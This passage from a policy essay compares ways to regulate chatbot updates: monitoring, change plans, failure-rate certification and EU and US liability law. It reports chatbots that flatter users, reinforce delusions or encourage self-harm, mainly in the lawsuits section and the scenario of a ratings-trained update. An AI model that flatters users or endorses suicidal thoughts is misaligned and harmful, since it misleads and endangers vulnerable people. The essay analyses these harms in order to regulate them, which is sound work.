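Rare harm can also be hard to see in a small trial. Suppose that ten in every million users of a chatbot have a severe crisis in an ordinary week, and that an update raises this to eleven. If the company first gives the update to 8 million people, it should expect 88 crises a week among them instead of 80. The weekly number would vary by about nine by chance, so the company would probably not notice the increase.

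With 800 million users, the company should expect 8,800 crises a week instead of 8,000, and chance variation would be only about 90. The increase would be unmistakable if the company counted crises accurately and nothing else had changed, but the update would already be causing 800 additional crises a week. These rates are invented, but they show why a company needs to monitor its chatbot after full release even if a careful trial found no problem.

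### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before their sale, lets the maker of an AI device seek approval for future changes by including a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still require a new application.

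The maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The maker might promise to release a new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The FDA decides whether that test is good enough. The maker then applies the test to each new version, and can ask the FDA to approve a revised plan if the test becomes outdated.

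The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems plan for changes in a similar way, but both schemes depend on an initial assessment that an ordinary chatbot never undergoes. They also suit the stroke program better than a chatbot, because the program has one purpose and doctors can usually check whether its result was right. A chatbot's maker would have to say which of its many behaviours must stay the same and how to measure them. If the plan left out an important behaviour, the maker could follow the plan fully and still release a harmful update.

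### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl point out that laws on risky AI rarely specify how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a public authority first set a maximum failure rate, δ, and define the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then establish whether a system stays within that limit. An outside body could run the test without access to the model's internals, and would repeat it after every material update.

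The worked example is automatic emergency braking in cars. The tester takes images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, alters each one many times by adding glare, scratches or noise, and estimates how often these changes make the system miss the pedestrian. The average over all the images is the estimated failure rate. The system passes only if this estimate plus a margin of error is no higher than δ.

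Levy and Perl borrow a limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation. Their margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about how far an average in a sample can be from the true average. To be 99% confident that the true rate is no more than *t* above the estimate, the tester needs a sample of this size:

n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²)

If *t* is one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which nobody could collect. The method therefore needs a much looser limit or a different statistical test.

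A chatbot might have a more realistic limit. Suppose an authority allows it to encourage self-harm in at most one of every 1,000 replies to people who mention suicidal thoughts. If a tester draws replies at random and finds no failures, a simpler calculation applies:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Testing about 4,603 replies would be enough for 99% confidence. That is feasible, but the limit may be too weak. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If each received just one relevant reply, a limit of one dangerous reply in 1,000 would allow up to 1,200 dangerous replies a week.

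It is also harder to tell when a chatbot has failed than when a car has failed to detect a pedestrian. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. The authority would also have to choose what to count. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) observe that a probability is ambiguous until someone defines the events it covers. The same chatbot could look very safe per reply and much less safe per user per year. They warn that companies that choose their own method may engage in "risk hacking", measuring risk in a way that puts their systems in a lighter category. Levy and Perl's scheme reduces this danger because an authority publicly sets the limit before the test.

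### Liability for defective software in the EU

Liability law makes a company pay after its product has injured someone. A court decides whether the particular product was defective, so the law doesn't need a list of dangerous uses. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to prevent harm that no regulator has mentioned.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. The French AI news site ActuIA explains in *Agents IA* (2026) that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A company that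 puts its name on a companion chatbot would therefore be responsible even if another developer built the model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with updates better than the AI Act's tiers do. A manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared only after release, but the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that this defence fails if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. According to the legal research service DataGuidance, substantially modifying a product through an update or continuous learning also counts as placing it on the market again. Product Law Perspective (2026) points out that older software can therefore come under the directive.

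The Directive covers medically recognised damage to mental health as well as physical injury. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Courts can therefore order the company to disclose it. They may also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

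It is unclear whether liability extends to harm caused by what a chatbot says. Under a recital, information is not a product, so liability should not extend to content such as that of an e-book. A person whose chatbot encouraged a delusion would argue that the chatbot's design was defective, but the company could reply that the complaint was really about information.

The Directive also needs national laws to put it into practice. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies behind a system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of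 the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposal.

### The *Garcia* ruling and American law

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia*, the case about the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, allowed the product-liability claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within the app. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

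Flattery shows how hard that distinction will be to draw. A company's choice to reward agreeable replies in training looks like a design decision, but the user sees the result only as words.

The ruling is weak authority for later cases. The judge had to assume that the mother's factual allegations were true, and the court dismissed the case after the settlement, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis of the speech question cursory. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

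Other courts have disagreed about similar technology. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California court held that social media platforms are not products, although the plaintiffs won on negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product either in three Florida lawsuits over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco may produce a clearer answer. The plaintiffs in those cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

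But courts can explain what makes a chatbot defective only if cases reach a judgment. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle several families' claims together. A settlement may be the best result for a family, but other companies learn little from it about what they must change.

Congress could make the law clearer. Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The AI publication Transformer reported in early December 2026 that three broader proposals would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but none is law.

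### A more flattering chatbot under each rule

Suppose that a company trains a popular chatbot further on users' ratings, and the new version agrees with people too readily. The rules would treat the update as follows:

| Rule | Before release | After release | When the rule would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Catches it if a required test measures flattery | Catches it if the developer must repeat such a test | The thresholds cover only abilities such as hacking |
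| Developer regulation | May catch it if the developer must test for changes in behaviour | May appear in the next regular report | The developer is small, or the law covers only catastrophes |
| Monitoring | Does not apply | Catches it if the provider measures flattery or notices the harm | The harm is mild, or the provider blames something else |
| Change plan | Catches it if the plan excludes such training or limits flattery | Depends on separate monitoring | The plan allows the training and its tests ignore flattery |
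| Certification | Catches it if the authority has limited flattery | Catches it on a repeated test | Nobody has set a limit |
| Liability | Gives the company a reason to be careful | Applies if an injured person can prove a claim | Users become dependent without a recognised injury |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not cover the update, because they concern catastrophic risks. Capability thresholds are also a poor fit, because the update changed how readily the chatbot agrees with people and may not have made it more capable.

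Most of the pre-release checks work only if somebody has already identified flattery as a danger, a weakness they share with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A law can easily require a test for flattery now, but the next harmful update may have a different fault.

A change plan is a partial exception, because a change outside the plan needs approval even if nobody knows why it might be dangerous. If the plan had not mentioned training on users' ratings, the company would have needed approval to do it. A regulator that relied on the company's own tests might still have approved the update.

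Monitoring has the best chance of finding a fault that nobody expected, but only after people have encountered it. Monitoring and testing therefore work better together. Once monitoring reveals a problem, the authority can require a test for it before each later release. The EU's Directive accepts as a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but a company that skipped the test would find this harder to argue in court.

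### Objections to the new triggers

Cost is the most serious objection to checks before release. A full review of each of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would have been expensive and would have delayed improvements. Classifying systems by use can be expensive too. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment under the bill, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

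Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge tests and safety plans. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. It points to the American securities industry, where a body that draws on the industry's own expertise writes rules for firms. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes how such a body could work for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body might attract better experts than a public authority can, but the industry could also come to control it. The article proposes to address this by carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor.

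A high spending threshold exempts small companies, but liability rules still apply to them. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, argues that the Product Liability Directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that make their own software. Such a firm may not know whether an update counts as a substantial modification or how a court would judge a chatbot's tone, and a single lawsuit could ruin it. Exempting small firms from liability would solve that problem but leave their users with less protection, even though they can be injured just as badly as a large company's users.

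All these rules also rely heavily on companies' own data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public will have to depend on large developers for information about their models for the foreseeable future. A company can choose flattering measurements, overlook a pattern or decide that a user's crisis had another cause. Outside audits, access for researchers and court orders to disclose evidence would help. But these measures would also expose more of what users confide in chatbots, so that access needs strict limits.

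### Keeping the tiers and adding monitoring

These difficulties are a reason to add to the risk tiers instead of replacing them. The present rules could still cover uses such as recruitment and exam scoring, while monitoring would cover chatbots, whose uses and behaviour are harder to predict.

Moving every chatbot into the high-risk tier would also bring monitoring, but it would add many duties designed for other systems. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided the Act's main high-risk provisions into 87 requirements. They classified 27 as directly addressing risks specific to AI, 40 as requirements for internal processes and 20 as documentation. The exact numbers are uncertain because the four people who did the classifying had similar backgrounds and worked at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements were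 specific to AI.

Schnitzer and colleagues used these requirements to derive a list of 40 sources of risk, including biased data, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, and feedback loops that reinforce bias. The list does not include flattery or emotional dependence. The Act's general duty to manage risks is broader than the list, so a provider of a high-risk system would still have to look for these dangers if they were foreseeable. But much of the provider's work would concern other things.

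A lighter duty could apply to chatbots in the disclosure tier. Providers would record complaints, report deaths and serious injuries that their chatbots may have contributed to, and compare a few important behaviours before and after each major update, such as flattery, replies to suicidal users and attempts to keep people talking. The authority would choose the measures and revise them as new problems appeared, and independent researchers would check a sample of the results. Large providers could afford detailed measurements, while the provider of a small companion app might only have to keep records, run a standard set of tests and report serious harm.

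This would require new legislation and would not prevent the first harm from an unexpected fault, and a badly designed duty could produce many reports that nobody reads. But it would cost much less than a full assessment of every update, and it would cover the companion apps that fall below the thresholds for large developers and powerful models. It would also start to produce the documented evidence of harm that the Commission has lacked since 2021.
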